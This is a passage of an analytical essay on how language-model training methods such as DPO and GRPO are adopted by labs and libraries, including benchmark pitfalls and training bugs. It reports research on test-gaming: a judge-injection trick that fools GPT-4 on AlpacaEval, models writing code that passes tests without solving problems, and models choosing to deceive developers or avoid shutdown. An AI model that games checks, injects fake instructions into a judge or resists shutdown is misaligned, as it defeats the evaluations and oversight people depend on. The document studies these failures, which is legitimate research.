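Meta's engineers also changed DPO by excluding formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta had found that this could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

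They also added a term that rewards the model directly for giving the preferred answer a high probability:

loss = DPO loss − 0.2 × log πθ(y⁺ | x)

Meta's extra term addresses the weakness described earlier, that DPO's loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. In standard DPO, log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, but the extra term makes the first pair's loss 0.6 higher, before any averaging over the length of the answer. NVIDIA added a similar term when it used DPO on Nemotron-4 340B, which came out in June 2024.

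Meta changed the public recipe. Its learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times Zephyr's, and its engineers repeated the training over several rounds with newly collected preferences. Somebody at the company had to notice the strange endings in the model's answers, connect them to the loss, and keep working on DPO when PPO was available.

DPO had expert supporters inside Meta before it released Llama 3. In January 2024, Meta researchers published *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which they trained Llama 2 70B through repeated rounds of DPO. Some of them then wrote the paper that the Llama 3 report cites for the term it added to the DPO loss. There seems to be no public account of whether they argued for using DPO in Llama 3, or of who made the decision. But Llama 3 is a poor example of adoption without an internal champion, because several Meta employees had already built their own research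 on DPO.

### Why did SLiC-HF not catch on?

SLiC-HF, short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, came from researchers at Google and appeared 12 days before DPO. It also trains a model on better and worse answers without PPO. For one example, its loss is

loss = max(0, δ − log πθ(y⁺ | x) + log πθ(y⁻ | x)) − λ × log πθ(y* | x)

The first part of the loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one until the gap reaches a margin, δ. If δ is 1, this part is 0.6 when the gap is 0.4 and zero when the gap is 1 or more. The second part, weighted by λ, keeps the model close to good existing answers by rewarding it for giving a higher probability to a target answer *y\**, which can come from the fine-tuning data.

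Unlike DPO, SLiC-HF doesn't need a reference model in memory. The second part of its loss also resembles the term that Meta later added to DPO. It is therefore hard to argue that DPO spread more widely because SLiC-HF's loss was more complicated or less suitable.

One clear difference is that the Stanford researchers released a reference implementation of DPO, while Google does not appear to have released one for SLiC-HF. Google's experiments also used T5, a family of models with a separate encoder and decoder, whereas most people training open chat models in 2023 used decoder-only models such as LLaMA. To use SLiC-HF, they would have had to write the loss themselves and then find out whether Google's settings worked on a different kind of model.

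However, the two papers also differed in other ways. Google tested SLiC-HF on one task, summarizing Reddit posts. The DPO paper covered summarization, dialogue and controlling a text's sentiment, and derived its loss from the same objective that RLHF optimizes. One version of SLiC-HF samples new answers from the model and has another model rank them, which requires some of the steps that small teams wanted to avoid. DPO may also have benefited from a memorable subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

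The history of TRL's DPO trainer after its launch is evidence against a strong effect of library code. TRL's developers later added SLiC's margin-based loss to the trainer, so users could try SLiC's main idea by changing one setting. This version is a mixture of SLiC and DPO because it compares log-ratios with a reference model. It did not become a common choice. By then DPO had the Zephyr model, a growing set of recipes and many experienced users, and the new option had nothing comparable.

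Lambert attributes the failure of SLiC-HF to "a combination of factors" and warns that "unwinding the adoption of research methods is always a tricky task". That caution seems right, since SLiC-HF and DPO differ in at least four ways and we can't determine from comparing them which difference mattered. The comparison is consistent with early public code having helped DPO. It also suggests that code helps a method much less if it is released after a rival is established.

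### Where the DPO authors went

A method's inventor can become its internal champion by joining a lab. Three of the six DPO authors were students or recent graduates when the method took off, and all three went on to AI companies: Eric Mitchell to OpenAI, Archit Sharma to Google DeepMind and, later, Rafael Rafailov to Thinking Machines Lab. Chelsea Finn co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and Stefano Ermon co-founded Inception, which builds diffusion-based language models. Christopher Manning was already a senior professor at Stanford.

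None of DPO's six inventors appears to have worked at Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI, Mistral or Meta before those organizations adopted the method. These are the best-documented adoptions, and they are good evidence that several labs can adopt a university method without hiring its inventors, but not that labs can adopt one without anyone inside arguing for it.

OpenAI may be an exception. In December 2024 it began to offer DPO to customers for fine-tuning its models on their own preferences, and Mitchell was already working there. He may have influenced that decision, but DPO had been popular for more than a year, so customers may have asked for it. The service also doesn't show that OpenAI trained its own released models with DPO, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published enough to establish whether it did so.

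### GRPO spent almost a year without library code

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in its paper on DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Pan dates the paper's first public version to 5 February 2024 and the method's first appearance in any of the seven libraries to 20 January 2025. The gap was 350 days, compared with a median of 30 days for the more recent methods in the same study. DeepSeek also released DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, on 20 January.

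Labs were using GRPO before any of the seven libraries included it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2 with it in May 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 in December. Alibaba's Qwen team used it for Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, four months before the first of the libraries added it. This was the method's first documented move from one lab to another, and it cannot have depended on these libraries. DeepSeek had not released its training code, so the Qwen team probably worked from the paper. We don't know who at Alibaba proposed the method.

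R1's release cannot have prompted Hugging Face to start writing its GRPO trainer, though DeepSeek-V3 or an earlier preview of R1 may have. Hugging Face's *trl metrics*, a dataset of comments from TRL's GitHub page, shows that the pull request for GRPO was open by 13 January 2025, a week before R1 came out. Hugging Face released the trainer in version 0.14.0 at the end of January. The documentation page for that version, *GRPO Trainer*, cites the DeepSeekMath paper for the method. The information needed to write the trainer had been public for almost a year, so Hugging Face must have lacked a reason to write it sooner.

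The comments also show why a paper isn't always enough. On 15 January, a TRL maintainer worked through GRPO's objective and noted that the paper's experiments updated the model only once per batch of answers, which, as described earlier, makes every probability ratio 1. GRPO also adjusts the answers' scores so that they average zero for each prompt. The maintainer concluded that these scores cancel out and that GRPO only keeps the model close to its reference model, which would make it useless for learning to solve problems.

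The cancellation makes the objective's value zero but not its slope, and training uses the slope. Suppose two single-token answers have scores of +1 and −1. When both ratios are 1, the average of ratio times score is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. If a small change to the model makes the good answer 1 percent more likely and the bad one 1 percent less likely, the average rises to (1.01 − 0.99)/2 = 0.01, so training favors that change. This is why TRL's finished trainer keeps the ratio in the calculation even when it is exactly 1.

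Someone at Hugging Face sorted this out once, so the thousands of people who later used the trainer did not have to. In another pull request that week, the maintainers found that vLLM made generation 2.2 times faster, but results seemed significantly worse at its default numerical precision. A problem like this could make a small team give up on a method during a trial.

### RLOO had the code first

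RLOO is a better test of the effect of library code than GRPO's own dates are. Researchers at Cohere published a paper proposing RLOO for language models on 22 February 2024, 17 days after GRPO became public. According to Pan's catalog, RLOO first appeared in one of the seven libraries on 22 May 2024. Library users could therefore run RLOO eight months before they could run GRPO.

RLOO and GRPO both sample several answers to a prompt and judge each against the others, which removes the need for PPO's value model. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the standard deviation. The table shows four answers, of which only the first is correct.

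| Answer | Reward | RLOO score | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

For this prompt, every GRPO score is 1.73 times the RLOO score, so both methods push the model in the same direction. They weight prompts differently because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which depends on how many answers are correct. GRPO also limits how far the probability ratio can move. But a team training a model on math problems in mid-2024 could have gotten most of what GRPO offers by using RLOO from a public library.

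GRPO overtook RLOO within weeks of R1, although RLOO should have had a large advantage if ready code were the main cause of a method's spread. On 14 January 2025, according to Hugging Face's dataset, a TRL maintainer still thought RLOO was new enough for developers to make changes to its trainer that would break users' programs. All seven libraries now have GRPO and five have RLOO, and many later methods are variants of GRPO.

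The obvious difference is R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 on difficult math and programming tests, and DeepSeek released its weights. Pan lists R1's training system as in-house, so public libraries contributed little or nothing to the result that created demand for GRPO. The libraries were adapting to a change that had started elsewhere. Hugging Face later wrote that GRPO and similar methods "shifted the center again", away from the designs on which earlier libraries had been built.

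Library code still had an effect after January 2025. Hugging Face started Open-R1, an attempt to rebuild the parts of R1's training that DeepSeek had not released, and trained its models with TRL. By October 2026, according to Pan's figures, Open-R1 had 26,475 GitHub stars, more than TRL. Working code also made it easier to study GRPO's faults. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO papers both proposed corrections in March 2025, and large labs later reported using their methods. GRPO's code may therefore have influenced those labs more through the improvements other people developed with it than through GRPO itself, which the labs almost certainly knew about already.

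### Which of the champion's functions did code perform?

| Function | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The paper, then the Zephyr and Tülu 2 models | R1 for most people, the DeepSeekMath paper for Alibaba |
| Vouching | Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, then Meta's own comparison with PPO | DeepSeek's results with R1 |
| Securing people and compute | DPO's low cost reduced the need, but lab staff still had to obtain the rest | DeepSeek for R1, and each lab's staff for later models |
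| Fitting | The reference implementation and TRL for small teams, and the labs' engineers for their own stacks | Library code for small teams, and the labs' engineers for their own stacks |
| Persisting | The Zephyr team, and Meta's engineers when DPO caused strange endings | DeepSeek, through a year of models before R1 |
| Maintaining | Hugging Face and TRL's contributors for the public version, each lab for its own | The libraries' developers for the public versions, each lab for its own |

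Library code clearly saved teams that trained with a library from having to fit DPO and GRPO into their training code themselves. For labs with an in-house stack, it was at most a useful example. DPO also took few resources to try, so an employee who wanted to test it had less to ask for. But that advantage came from the method rather than the library, and the institute's team had it without using TRL's trainer.

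People vouched for both methods and persisted with them. For DPO, many of them were at Hugging Face, which had a reason to spend months on a university's method because it gains when people use its library. For GRPO, they were at DeepSeek, which had invented it. By the time most labs had to decide whether to adopt either method, someone outside the lab had already done the uncertain early work and released a model as proof, so an internal champion had much less left to argue for.

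## Can a quick benchmark win do the persuading?

Most outside methods come with a table of benchmark scores rather than a model as convincing as Zephyr or R1. For an engineer who has never heard of the inventors, those scores are the main reason to think the method works. A benchmark has fixed questions and scoring, so anyone who has the trained model can rerun it and check the score. If a library also makes the training cheap, she can check the whole claim in a few days without trusting the inventors. She could then rely on the public score instead of needing a champion to vouch for the evidence.

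How persuasive a quick benchmark win can be depends on how often the score is wrong. The score can be a *false positive*, a gain that doesn't improve the lab's own models, or a *false negative*, where a good method looks useless because something else went wrong in the trial.

### When a language model does the marking

Many of the scores quoted for chat models in 2023 and 2024 came from other language models. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a model responds to 805 instructions, and GPT-4 judges whether each answer is better than a reference model's. According to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024), automatic benchmarks are appealing because they are quick and cheap, their rankings correlate well with Chatbot Arena's, and a high score is good publicity. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people and takes weeks or months to rank a new model.

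These automatic judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so a training method could raise a model's score just by making its answers longer. AlpacaEval therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which is meant to remove this advantage.

Zheng and colleagues tested the benchmark with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every instruction. Simple pleas such as "Pick me!" won less than 1 percent of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's form and contained a fake instruction with two empty answers. GPT-4, the judge, treated this as the real comparison and, because the answers were identical, tended to choose the first, which the text had labeled as the null model's.

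This trick achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8 percent, and an automated search for a better opening string raised it to 86.5 percent. The best verified real model at the time scored 57.5 percent. Without length control, the null model's final win rate was 76.9 percent. Length control was intended to make the benchmark harder to game, but it added almost ten points to the null model's score because the model's output was short.

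Anyone who read one of the null model's answers would have noticed the problem. Length bias is a bigger worry for adoption because it can raise scores without anyone cheating. An inventor can honestly report a gain that comes from longer answers, and a second team that reruns the benchmark will get the same gain even if the answers are no better.

### What survives a controlled comparison

Math benchmarks largely avoid this problem because a program can check the final answer, but the papers that report gains on them give conflicting advice. GRPO divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of its group, REINFORCE++ uses that of the whole batch, and the Dr. GRPO paper recommends not dividing at all. Each paper has results that support its choice, but the papers used different models, data and settings.

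Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested such techniques under the same conditions. The team, many of them at Alibaba, used the company's ROLL library and started from PPO's loss without a value model. They trained base (pretrained only) and aligned (already post-trained) versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using easy, medium and hard training sets of 5,000 problems each. They then tested the models on six math benchmarks. Their published configuration allows 500 steps with 1,024 answers per step.

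Most of the techniques helped only in some settings. Clip-higher, which all seven of Pan's libraries include, improved the aligned models but did little for the base models and sometimes harmed them. The best upper limit was 0.28 (the value in the DAPO paper) for the aligned 8-billion-parameter model and 0.32 (the highest value tested) for the 4-billion-parameter model. Averaging the loss over tokens helped base models, but aligned models usually did better with an average over answers. Overlong filtering helped considerably when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, but much less when the limit was 20,000.

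Liu and colleagues then combined two techniques that had worked well on base models, and called the result Lite PPO. It subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the batch's standard deviation and averages the loss over tokens. It beat GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on the base models. On the smaller model, the rival methods peaked and then collapsed, so a trial that stopped at the peak would have made them look much better.

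These results cover one family of models and one subject. The shaded bands in the paper's charts show how much accuracy fluctuated during a run, not how much it would differ between repeated runs.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did measure this, in a far more expensive study conducted mainly at Meta. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems held out of the training set. They then fitted a curve to the share of answers that were correct:

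R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (M / C)ᴮ]

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the run approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A method can therefore be better because it has a higher ceiling or because it approaches its ceiling with less compute.

A quick win can mislead. Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 0.30 with B = 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.50 and M = 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 and M = 4,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the fast method leads by 0.40 to 0.36. They are tied at 5,000, and by 16,000 the slow method leads by 0.54 to 0.49.

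Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals. Small batches looked better early on but levelled off at lower performance than large ones, and allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a better final result. The early part of a run was so unreliable that they usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their curve fits. A machine with eight of the same GPUs would need almost eight days to reach that point, which is longer than many first trials.

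"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first compared techniques in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. It then reverted one component at a time to its original setting and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Many of the differences seen in the shorter runs shrank.

| Technique | Result in Liu and colleagues | Result in Khatri and colleagues |
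|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the batch's standard deviation | Clearly better than the group's on base models | About the same as the alternatives, slightly ahead |
| GSPO or CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Not tested | Much higher ceiling at first; within ScaleRL, CISPO had a similar ceiling to DAPO but learned more efficiently |
| 32-bit precision in the model's last layer | Not tested | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 at first; little difference within ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model, but a benefit on a larger one |

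CISPO's efficiency advantage held up best. Its curve within ScaleRL had a B of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for DAPO's loss, and CISPO was also less sensitive to its clipping limit. These are useful gains, but they support a smaller claim than the first comparison suggested.

Three repeats of the ScaleRL run gave a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling. Each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, so measuring how much of a difference could be luck took 48,000. Most teams can't afford that much compute, so they can't tell whether a gain of one or two points is real. The need for such expensive evidence may also help explain why libraries more often adopted methods from papers with large-scale experiments.

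Fitting a curve to a smaller run and extrapolating reduces the compute needed for a test, but only within limits. Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau appears only late in training, after the point most teams with limited compute can reach. In its experiments, predictions on math were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, while predictions on coding and planning were more variable. A frontier lab's final run uses far more than twice the compute of a trial lasting a few days.

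### How a good method can fail a trial

The large gain from 32-bit precision came from reducing a numerical error that had been hurting the model's performance, not from a better learning algorithm. Anyone who tested a good algorithm without this fix might have blamed the algorithm for the poor result.

The error occurs because reinforcement learning libraries usually run the model in two different programs.

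1. A generation engine such as vLLM writes the answers. It picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated.
2. The training program has the same weights. It calculates the tokens' probabilities again to work out how to change those weights.
3. The two programs use different low-level code, batching and numerical precision, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so their probabilities differ slightly.
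4. The training program treats the answers as samples from its own version of the model. But they came from the generator's version, so some tokens appear too often and others too rarely.

If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.05, the token appears twice as often as the trainer's probability implies, so it has twice the influence it should. The differences are normally much smaller, but they can accumulate. If the two programs differed by 0.1 percent on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 2.7.

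Yao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to this mismatch in an August 2025 blog post. Their remedy, *truncated importance sampling*, multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. In the example above, the factor is 0.5, which cancels the token's extra influence. The method also caps the factor, for instance at 2, to stop a few rare tokens from dominating the update. Without the cap, a token with probabilities of 0.10 in the trainer and 0.02 in the generator would have a factor of 5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cap as accepting a small bias in return for less erratic updates.

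Yao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with and without the correction, using 32 high-end GPUs. Developers of verl, slime and OpenRLHF added the correction to their libraries, and TRL now applies it by default when vLLM generates the answers. Before the libraries included it, a team could have followed a paper exactly and still had a run fail because of the mismatch.

Users don't often identify such causes. Pan found 48 public reports of training failures in the seven libraries' issues and discussions. The mismatch was the most commonly named cause, with 12 reports, but in 23 the user described a collapse or divergence without naming a cause. A team in that position can easily decide that the method is unstable and drop it.

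A wrong default can have the same effect, as TRL's original learning rate for DPO probably did. An engineer can find a wrong default by comparing it with the paper, but errors deep inside the library are much harder to find.

### A bug that changed published comparisons

One such error affected *gradient accumulation*, which many teams use when a batch is too big for their GPUs' memory. The program splits the batch into smaller parts, calculates a gradient for each and combines the gradients before updating the weights. The result should be the same as if the whole batch had been processed at once.

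Several libraries computed the average loss incorrectly. They averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages, although the parts contained different numbers of tokens. Suppose one part has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average is 1.9, but the average of the two averages is 1.5, because each token in the short part counts nine times as much as one in the long part.

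Other developers had documented this error in 2024. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trace it to pretraining code, where every part normally has the same number of tokens and the shortcut is harmless. They found it in OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and early versions of verl. Verl's developers fixed it in November 2025, but the other two libraries still had it when the paper came out in April 2026. TRL's users need to watch for a similar problem, because Hugging Face's settings for Lite PPO split each batch into 32 parts, and Hugging Face warns that the trainer doesn't average the loss over all the parts together.

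Limozin and colleagues also found a more damaging bug in DeepSpeed, a package that several libraries use to spread training over many GPUs. It affected runs that save GPU memory by moving the optimizer to the computer's main processor. When a batch was split into parts, DeepSpeed copied only the first part's gradient to the optimizer. A team that split each batch into eight parts would have lost seven-eighths of its training signal. The program didn't crash, and the model still improved, but less than it should have.

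The bug had entered DeepSpeed in September 2024, and it could affect training with TRL, OpenRLHF or LLaMA-Factory. To measure the effect, Limozin and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter math model, fixing one bug at a time.

| Training code | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| With only the averaging error fixed | 49.1 |
| With only the DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
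| With both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, as an independent check | 53.8 |

*Figures from Limozin and colleagues. Each is an average of three runs.*

These bugs affected published claims about *mixed-policy* methods, which combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage instead of the usual two, with fine-tuning first. Several papers had reported that mixing was better, but their mixed-policy results came from verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, and their fine-tuning baselines came from the faulty code. The DeepSpeed bug therefore lowered only the baseline scores.

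With correct code, the usual two-stage approach averaged 57.0 on math benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed-policy method. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. One mixed-policy method, SRFT, did better on tests outside mathematics. Poor settings rather than the bugs had lowered the score of SRFT's baseline, including a learning rate a tenth of that used in the other papers. Better settings raised that score by 5.5 points.

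The same bugs had produced false positives for the new methods and a false negative for the old one. They also weaken the case for trusting a result because anyone can rerun it. A second team that used the same library with the same settings would have reproduced the low baseline and taken this as confirmation. Shared code lets more people find a bug, but until someone does, everyone who uses it makes the same mistake. Limozin and colleagues needed a second, independently written library to see that the first was wrong.

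### How CISPO got into TRL

MiniMax published CISPO, the loss that did well in the Meta study, in June 2025. In GRPO and DAPO, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability ratio passes the limit in the direction training is pushing it. CISPO caps the ratio but keeps the token in the update. This difference matters most for rare tokens, whose probabilities can change by a large factor in one step.

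MiniMax had strong evidence for CISPO from the start, since it had used the method to train a 456-billion-parameter model and had released that model. Yet CISPO took up to 135 days to reach a library. TRL added it even later, and Pan says the contributor named the commit after the study by Khatri and colleagues.

The name suggests that the comparison prompted the addition, although TRL's developers might have added CISPO anyway. If it did, a careful test by people with no stake in CISPO got the method into TRL when its inventors' results and released model had not. None of the researchers worked at MiniMax, and they tested CISPO against GSPO and DAPO under the same conditions. A library user who trusts their work doesn't have to decide whether to trust MiniMax.

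This was hardly a quick benchmark win, however, since a large company paid for the compute and the researchers chose CISPO as one of only a few losses to test. Personal contact may have mattered too. The acknowledgments thank a "Lewis Turnstall", presumably Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, for comments on drafts. There is no evidence that he was involved in the commit, but at least one person close to TRL seems to have known about the study before it came out.

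### Why NeMo-RL dropped a correct fix

The KL-gradient correction that NeMo-RL's developers withdrew in 2025 came from a paper by Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos. The KL penalty measures how far the model has drifted from its reference model, averaged over the model's own answers. Training changes both the log-ratio for each answer and how often each answer appears. Code that accounts only for the change in the log-ratio can get the gradient wrong.

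Suppose there are only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The penalty is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193. If the model drifts further, to 0.81 and 0.19, the penalty rises to about 0.207. But if the code updates only the probabilities inside the logarithms and leaves the 0.8 and 0.2 in front unchanged, the total hardly moves. This simple version of the penalty would then exert almost no pull back toward the reference on average, even though it was switched on. Other formulas produce different errors.

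NeMo-RL's developer withdrew the correction because experiments showed no gain, but a benchmark score is a poor test of the correction. The KL penalty is often a small part of the loss, so calculating it properly may not change a math score by more than the noise between runs. The penalty is meant to limit drift, which a math score doesn't directly measure. The stronger argument for the correction was that the old calculation was wrong, which an engineer could verify on paper.

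The bug fix that restored the correction a year later cites Tang and Munos's paper, but Pan doesn't say who wrote the fix or whether they knew about the first attempt. The correction may have returned only because somebody happened to be fixing that part of the code. A champion who understood the mathematics could have argued in June 2025 that the experiment tested the wrong thing, and might have saved users a year of training with the faulty gradient.

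### Don't labs rerun everything on their own models?

A natural objection is that none of this matters much, because no serious lab adopts a method because of someone else's benchmark. A serious lab runs its own trial, then a larger one, and drops the method if the gain disappears. The model reports support this. MiniMax tried clip-higher, the Ring-1T team tried truncated importance sampling, and neither kept the method.

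The objection is largely right about false positives. An exaggerated score leads the lab to waste a trial, but with library code that trial takes little work. A small trial can still rank methods wrongly, and a lab that uses the same packages as the inventors may share their bugs. But each later stage of testing gives the lab another chance to catch the mistake before it trains a model for release.

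False negatives are less likely to be corrected than false positives because a lab doesn't normally retest a method that failed. Suppose a lab tries 100 methods, of which 5 would really help. Bugs and bad settings hide half of the real improvements, and 10 percent of the useless methods look good by chance. On average, 2.5 good methods and 9.5 useless ones pass the first trial. Larger trials can weed out the useless ones. The other 2.5 good methods are among the 88 that failed, which the lab has no plans to retest.

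Retrying all 88 failed methods wouldn't be worth it. Only 2.8 percent of them are good, and if a second trial also misses half of the good ones, each retry has a 1.4 percent chance of success. In the earlier example, even a trial with library code needed a 2.5 percent chance to be worthwhile. The lab is right to ignore its failures as a group, although it loses half of the useful methods that way.

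A method that failed its first trial may still deserve a second. If an engineer notices that the first run used a learning rate a hundred times too high, or a version of DeepSpeed with the optimizer bug, she might reasonably put the chance of success at 10 percent, which is enough to justify trying again. A public bug report can give a reason to retry, but it won't mention the lab's old trial. The connection would be easier to spot if the lab recorded the settings and software versions used in each failed trial. Somebody would still have to read the report, remember the method and ask for another run.

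## Does this work for methods whose main benefit is safety?

An engineer could see the benefits of DPO quickly. Meta preferred it for Llama 3 because it needed less computing and scored better on instruction-following benchmarks. A method that makes a model less likely to deceive people or help with a crime may instead take extra computing and leave the usual scores unchanged or slightly lower. If public code spreads methods mainly by letting engineers see a gain for themselves, it should help less when the gain is hard to see.

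### No safety methods in TRL's index

On 24 August 2026, TRL's index of papers had 72 entries, each with Hugging Face's description of what the paper proposes. Judging by the titles and descriptions, none of the papers presents a safety method, meaning one that the researchers intended mainly to reduce harmful or deceptive behavior.

Three entries come close to counting as methods whose main benefit is safety. *Helping or Herding?* is about reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want, but TRL uses only the paper's formula for keeping a reward model's scores centered on zero. Another paper adds a term to DPO to stop the model from exploiting errors in its reward. A third, TR-DPO, reported gains in harmlessness along with coherence, correctness, detail and helpfulness. Counting all three would bring the share of safety methods to 4 percent.

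Libraries include few methods of any kind, so a count of zero doesn't show that TRL's maintainers are biased against safety. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) counted 24 recent methods for keeping a model safe when somebody fine-tunes it. If each had the 2.3 percent chance of inclusion that Pan found for reinforcement learning methods, the chance that none were included would be 57 percent.

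Labs also do much of their safety training with ordinary methods and safety data. An engineer can run standard DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer declines a dangerous request. Tice, Radmard and colleagues post-trained their models this way in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), and about 10 percent of their 270,000 preference pairs were safety examples. TRL can already run this kind of training, but its index has no methods that change the training algorithm to improve safety.

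### Two methods that need their own training code

Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in October 2023, changes the algorithm. Instead of giving one overall preference, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers train a reward model *R* on the first set of judgments and a cost model *C* on the second. The policy learns to maximize

R(x, y) − λ × C(x, y)

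A positive cost means the answer is unsafe. The program raises λ when the average cost is above a chosen limit and lowers it when the average is below. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safer answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Each answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. With λ = 0.5, the first answer scores 2 and the safer one scores 1.5. With λ = 1, the first scores 1 and the safer one scores 2.

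The Peking researchers released a reference implementation, their preference data and trained 7-billion-parameter models. But the method adds a cost model and a second value model to the four models PPO already uses, and it came out just as small teams were turning to DPO. TRL users can partly reproduce the method by giving the GRPO trainer two reward functions with fixed weights, but they would have to write the code that adjusts λ themselves.

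No frontier lab seems to have said that it used Safe RLHF. Before that paper came out, Meta had already trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, released in July 2023, so a lab that separates the two today may not have got the idea from that paper. TRL's index lists the Llama 2 report, but for a different technique, a margin that trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores of two answers when one is strongly preferred.

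Circuit breakers, from June 2024, need a different kind of code because they work on *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, rather than on token probabilities. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the new model's activations and the original's, with negative values counted as zero. It starts at 1, when the two are identical, and reaches 0 when they are perpendicular. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations, which keeps the new model's close to the original's. A model trained this way tends to produce nonsense soon after it starts a harmful answer.

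The inventors of circuit breakers worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the security company Gray Swan AI. They released code and two modified open models, and Gray Swan used the method in its own Cygnet models. The clearest sign of interest from a frontier lab is xAI's draft risk management framework of February 2025, which listed circuit breakers among possible safeguards. The framework doesn't show that xAI trained a released model with the method. xAI also had someone much like an internal champion, since Dan Hendrycks, one of the inventors, was a safety adviser to the company.

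### Two methods that change only the data

*Inoculation prompting* needs almost no code. Suppose a company's training examples teach a useful skill together with a bad habit. An engineer adds a sentence asking for the bad habit to each training prompt, trains as usual, and leaves the sentence out when people use the model.

Two groups published the idea in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model still learned to write in capitals but answered ordinary prompts in English. They suggest that the added sentence makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

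The method needs no extra data, no new loss and no access to the model's internals. Tan and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they didn't need a training library.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, applied the idea to programs that pass the supplied tests without solving the problem. Their training prompts asked for such programs, and the trained model then wrote more genuine solutions when the request was absent. They also found a quick way to choose the sentence, by testing which one most often produces the bad behavior before any training. This is only a rough guide, because the correlation behind it was noisy.

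*Alignment pretraining* also changes the data, but at an earlier stage. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These made up about 1 percent of the training data.

The researchers then gave the models scenarios with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The added synthetic documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions about topics the documents had not covered. Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the shares less, to 31 and 22 percent. After both models received the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless,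 the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

A lab could try this on a model it already has. A version trained on the documents only in its final billion tokens had a misalignment rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, close to the 13.2 percent of the version trained on them throughout. A full run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end GPU, so the final billion tokens would take about 36 hours if training time scales with the number of tokens.

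| Method | What changes in training | What is public | Public evidence of lab use | Lab employees among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adds a cost model and an adjustable penalty to PPO | Code, data and models | No known use at a frontier lab | None |
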